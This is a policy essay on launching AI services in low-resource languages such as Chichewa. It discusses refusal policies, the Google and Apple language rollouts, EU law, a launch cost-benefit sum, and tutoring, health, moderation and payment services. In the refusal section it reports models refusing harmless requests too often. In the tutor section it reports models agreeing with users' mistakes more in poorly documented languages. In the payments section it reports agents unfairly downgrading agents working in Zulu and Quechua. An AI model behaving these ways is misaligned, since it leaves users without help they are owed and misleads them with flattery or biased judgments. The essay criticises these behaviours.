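Olofsson (2025), in *When AI Can't Understand Your Language, Democracy Breaks Down*, comes closest to defending a wait. Olofsson, who works on AI governance at the United Nations but wrote in a personal capacity, wants minimum standards for each language a system claims to support. A model that fell short would not get approval for high-stakes tasks such as content moderation and civic information. Governments would also refuse to buy systems without evidence that they were reliable in the language the public uses.

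But Olofsson would apply this only to some uses, and also wants long-term public money for language data. Mukherjee and colleagues want models to refuse in languages where they are unreliable, and Lucas and colleagues want safety work to begin with about 20 languages. None of them argues that speakers of a language should go without AI altogether until its data, tests and safeguards are all good, and it is hard to find anyone who does. Few people therefore oppose the broad argument that waiting entrenches inequality. They mostly disagree about which uses need to pass a test first and who should pay for it.

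Song and colleagues point out that AI still cannot be systematically tested for safety in most low-resource languages. If a government adopted Olofsson's rule and did nothing else, it would ban high-stakes AI in those languages indefinitely. The rule would be a much better policy if it came with $11,400 for a basic safety test in each language.

### When the assistant refuses to answer

Mukherjee and colleagues think a model that cannot reliably support a language should openly refuse, then suggest a better-supported language or direct the user to a person. They also want companies to publish the rules for when their models refuse. They acknowledge that refusing is no substitute for being able to support the language, and they offer no formula for weighing the harm prevented by refusing against the help users lose.

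For a mother who reads only Chichewa, such a refusal is useful only if it includes the phone number of someone who speaks the language, because otherwise she is left waiting for help.

Lucas and colleagues describe further harms from refusing harmless requests. Users switch to another language, which leaves less data in their own, or they move to services with weaker rules. A model that refuses too often in Chichewa could therefore prolong the shortage of data that made it unreliable. Deciding task by task what to refuse would limit the damage. The assistant could answer questions about vaccination dates, pass questions about doses to a nurse, and answer more of those itself as it passed further tests.

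Lucas and colleagues propose starting with 20 languages when building safety into models' early training, choosing those in which many people already use AI. They do not propose withholding AI from speakers of other languages. This order is defensible because it protects the most existing users first, but it could easily favour languages that already have the best safeguards.

If all 20 languages came from the 25 best documented in the classification by Joshi and colleagues, speakers of all other languages, more than 3 billion people, would have to wait for the safety work. At 20 languages a year, developers would need 350 years to cover all 7,000. Many small communities may not want a chatbot, but speakers of hundreds of other languages might.

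To measure safety, Lucas and colleagues suggest testing at least two languages from each of the six resource classes, about 20 to 25 in total. This costs no more than testing 20 large languages, and developers would learn how their safeguards perform where data is scarcest, although a clinic would still not know whether they work in Chichewa.

### How Google and Apple added languages

Google and Apple have recently opened AI services to a few languages at a time, Google with AI Mode and Apple with Siri AI, a new version of its voice assistant.

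| Service | Date | Languages added |
|---|---|---|
| AI Mode | March 2025 | English, in public tests |
| AI Mode | September 2025 | Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese, Korean, Brazilian Portuguese |
| AI Mode | October 2025 | More than 35 |
| AI Mode | February 2026 | 53, for a total of just under 100 |
| Siri AI | 14 September 2026 | English |
| Siri AI | 26 October 2026 | French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Spanish |
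| Siri AI | Promised by the end of 2026 | Traditional Chinese, Norwegian, Turkish, Vietnamese |

AI Mode worked only in English for its first six months, even after it had reached more than 180 countries, according to Engadget's *Google expands AI Mode beyond English for the first time*. When Google added the next five languages, it said that search requires "a nuanced understanding of local information" as well as translation. Budaraju (2025), in *AI Mode is now available in more languages and locations*, gave a similar reason for the languages added in October, crediting Google's Gemini model with grasping "the subtleties of local languages". These are good reasons to take care over each language, but neither announcement reports test results for any of them.

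In March 2026, a year after the first English tests, Google announced that it was adding 13 African languages, including Hausa, Yoruba and Zulu, to its AI search tools. It chose them for their strong and growing use in search, according to ITWeb's *Google adds African languages to AI search tools* (2026). This reaches many people quickly, but it favours languages in which search already works. If Malawians search in English because the Chichewa results are poor, Google will see little demand for Chichewa.

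Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Mode Works In 53 New Languages* (2026) prints the full February list, which includes Icelandic, Faroese and Romansh but not Javanese, Igbo or Chichewa. Javanese has far more speakers than the first three combined. Google lists Chichewa among the languages its Gemini models can respond in, so the company evidently left it out of AI Mode for some reason other than a lack of model support.

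Google then stopped using a gradual rollout for one important feature, Search Live, which lets people talk to AI Mode aloud. Google had launched it in India in English and Hindi in 2025. In March 2026, it opened Search Live in every AI Mode language at once because a new voice model was "inherently multilingual", according to Google's *Search Live comes to more Indian languages* (2026). This could greatly help people who do not read easily. But nearly 100 languages got a voice service on the same day, and a model's general ability in many languages does not replace testing in each one.

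Apple moved faster but covers far fewer languages. In June it promised to start in English and add other languages quickly (*WWDC26*, 2026), and it added five after six weeks. Four more are due by the end of the year, according to MacDailyNews' *Apple's Siri AI now speaks French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, and Spanish* (2026).

Apple has given no date for German, Italian, Dutch, Danish, Swedish or simplified Chinese, although its other AI features already work in all six. The reason is probably legal. Most speakers of the five European languages live in the European Union, where Siri AI is not available on iPhones. In *macOS 27*, Apple blames this on the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law. Apple is also still working through regulatory requirements in China. A shortage of data cannot explain the order of release, because German has far more data than Norwegian.

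Apple Intelligence, Apple's wider set of AI features, worked only in English until spring 2025, according to The Star's *Apple's AI suite expanded to new languages but new Siri still missing* (2025). A later update added Danish, Norwegian and several other languages, as MacRumors' *iOS 26.1 Adds New Apple Intelligence Languages and Expands AirPods Live Translation* (2025) reports. The features now cover 16 languages, but not Hindi, Arabic or Swahili. Apple does not explain the order in which it adds languages, though it fits where people buy the most expensive phones.

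Both companies meet some of the seven conditions. Apple calls Siri AI a beta and does not offer it to children under 13, and Google warns about mistakes and asks for feedback. But neither announced a pass mark for each language, so outsiders cannot tell whether any language could have failed. These delays, like Bard's, were too short to be good evidence about whether waiting makes the divide permanent.

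### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act, one of the world's most comprehensive AI laws, does not generally require developers to report or guarantee performance in the languages of the people a system affects, though Olofsson notes an exception for a limited set of consumer-facing cases. The Act sets general accuracy requirements for high-risk systems, and a regulator could argue that these requirements cover every language people use those systems in. A clear rule would be better than leaving the question to a court.

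The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to publish indicators of how accurate their automated content moderation is in each official EU language. The requirement covers Maltese but not Catalan or Arabic, which many people in the EU also speak. It also doesn't set a minimum level of accuracy.

Some laws push companies to deploy moderation tools before testing them. Lucas and colleagues cite Freedom House, an American research and advocacy group, which counted at least 22 countries that require platforms to use automated moderation. Nicholas and Bhatia warn that short deadlines for removing posts can have the same effect, since only software can work fast enough. A platform under such a law might have to use a filter in a language nobody has tested it in.

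The Malawian health ministry could write the seven conditions into its contract with the assistant's supplier without waiting for better laws. These include a new Chichewa test whenever the supplier changes the model.

### A sum for choosing a launch

The ministry would need to know how many people each kind of launch helps and how many it harms. Published field results rarely include these numbers. Neither the chatbot project in Dowa nor the Rwandan study of written answers, for example, reports what happened to patients. A clinic could find out by phoning 200 users two weeks after their questions and asking what they did.

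The ministry could use such figures to compare its options, as in this invented example. Suppose that for every 1,000 health questions people have, an open launch helps 600 people and seriously misleads 30. A launch limited to low-risk questions helps 400 and seriously misleads 4. Waiting helps nobody and misleads nobody. Let *h* be the number of good answers needed to offset one serious error. The open launch is then worth 600 − 30*h*, the limited launch 400 − 4*h*, and waiting 0.

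| One serious error outweighs | Open launch | Limited launch | Waiting | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 good answers | 450 | 380 | 0 | Open |
| 20 | 0 | 320 | 0 | Limited |
| 50 | −900 | 200 | 0 | Limited |
| 150 | −3,900 | −200 | 0 | Waiting |

The open launch helps 200 more people than the limited launch and misleads 26 more. It is therefore the best option only when *h*, the number of good answers that one serious error outweighs, is below 200/26, or about 7.7. The limited launch is best when *h* is between 7.7 and 100, and waiting is best when *h* is above 100. So even someone who thinks one serious error outweighs 90 good answers should prefer the limited launch to waiting.

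The ministry should weigh errors against good answers to the same kind of question, which a single value of *h* doesn't do. Suppose an error about a vaccination date cancels out 5 good answers about dates, and an error about a feverish infant cancels out 50 good answers about dates. The low-risk questions are then worth 400 − 20 = 380. If good answers to both kinds of question were worth the same, the risky questions would be worth 200 − 1,300 = −1,100, and the clinic should open only the low-risk ones. But a good answer about a feverish infant is worth more than one about a date. If it is worth ten times as much, the risky questions are worth 2,000 − 1,300 = 700, and the clinic should open both.

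The sum also leaves out whom the errors affect. If the 600 people helped were mostly nurses who could check an answer in English, and the 30 misled were mostly mothers who could not, the open launch would look much worse than it does from the total alone. The sum doesn't include what the clinic learns, either. An open launch would reveal more about risky questions, but only if somebody recorded the mistakes, and the clinic could learn much of this by having nurses ask the assistant those questions before patients do.

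Lost trust could matter more than either. If a mother gets dangerous advice and tells her neighbours, they may ignore a much better assistant three years later, or stop trusting the clinic that recommended the first one. The zero for waiting is also too simple, because people can ask a general chatbot the same questions meanwhile, and it will mislead some of them.

### Four services

A homework tutor is the easiest of these services to open early. A pupil may lose some marks over a wrong answer about fractions, but a teacher has a fair chance of catching it, so the harm from one error might outweigh the benefit of only three or four good answers. With the invented figures, that favours an open launch. Waiting may also do more lasting harm here than in health, because study habits are hard to reverse.

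A school could open the tutor to whole classes but limit the subjects, starting with maths and adding history later because Anglocentric norms are more of a problem there. The test should include pupils who are confidently wrong, since the open models tested for sycophancy agreed with users' mistakes more often in poorly documented languages. If children used the tutor at home for a year and no teacher who reads Chichewa checked its answers, that would be deployment without safeguards, even if the subject were harmless.

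A maternal-health line needs much stricter limits. Its check for emergencies has to work on the original Chichewa, because translation into English can hide an emergency. In the Associated Press example, broken water became "thrown away water". Midwives should help write the check because they know how women describe labour.

The line should also send a message to a nurse unless it is clearly about something low-risk, such as the time of an appointment. The usual alternative is for the assistant to answer everything that does not match a list of danger signs, but then it also answers messages that describe a danger in words missing from the list. Sending unclear messages to a nurse is safer but needs more staff. If 400 of 1,000 messages a week went to a nurse and each took five minutes, the line would need about 33 hours of a nurse's time a week. A ministry that cannot pay for those hours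 should offer appointment reminders and leave medical questions for later.

In automated content moderation, limiting the users is much harder, because the people whose posts a platform removes never chose to use the filter. Nicholas and Bhatia describe how Google researchers found that their filter for toxic comments flagged tweets containing the Italian word *sfiga*, meaning "bad luck", as hate speech, a mistake that someone who reads Italian could spot at once. The training data had only three examples with that string of letters, and two were hateful, because the related word *sfigati* is an insult.

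Even a fairly accurate filter wrongly flags many harmless posts when harmful ones are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 posts in Hausa break the rules. A filter that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the rest would flag 80 harmful posts and 1,998 harmless ones. If the platform automatically removed every flagged post, about 96% of the removals would be wrong.

Withholding the filter also does harm, because threats and incitement stay online. Before Kenya's 2022 election, Facebook approved ads containing hate speech in English and Swahili, according to an investigation that Olofsson cites. Since Facebook approved the English ads too, language was not the only problem.

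A platform can start by running the filter without letting it remove anything and comparing its decisions with those of people who read Hausa. Next, the filter could send posts to those people for review. Reviewing 2,078 posts at a minute each would take about 35 hours. Automatic removal should come last, if at all, and only if users can appeal to a reviewer who reads Hausa.

An agent that makes payments is an AI system that can send money on a user's instructions. It looks like the riskiest of the four because it acts before anyone checks its work, and it could send money to the wrong person if it misunderstands one word. When Mukherjee and colleagues had agents work together in different languages, the agents also rated one another's answers, and nearly all of them gave much lower scores to agents working in Zulu and Quechua, whatever the task. The researchers call these patterns anecdotal,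 but a bank that used a second agent to approve payments should still check whether that agent rejects more legitimate requests in Zulu than in English.

A payments agent could reasonably open before a maternal-health line that only answers questions, because a bank can repay lost money but nobody can undo a missed labour. The bank could first let the agent report balances, then prepare payments that the user confirms by checking the name and the amount in figures, and only later send small sums by itself. With a limit of $5 per payment, 10,000 payments and an error rate of 1%, mistakes would cost at most $500. If the bank refunds that money, customers don't lose money because of the agent's poor Chichewa, and the bank has a reason to improve it before raising the limit. Without the limit and the refunds, the agent could empty a customer's account because of one misunderstood word.
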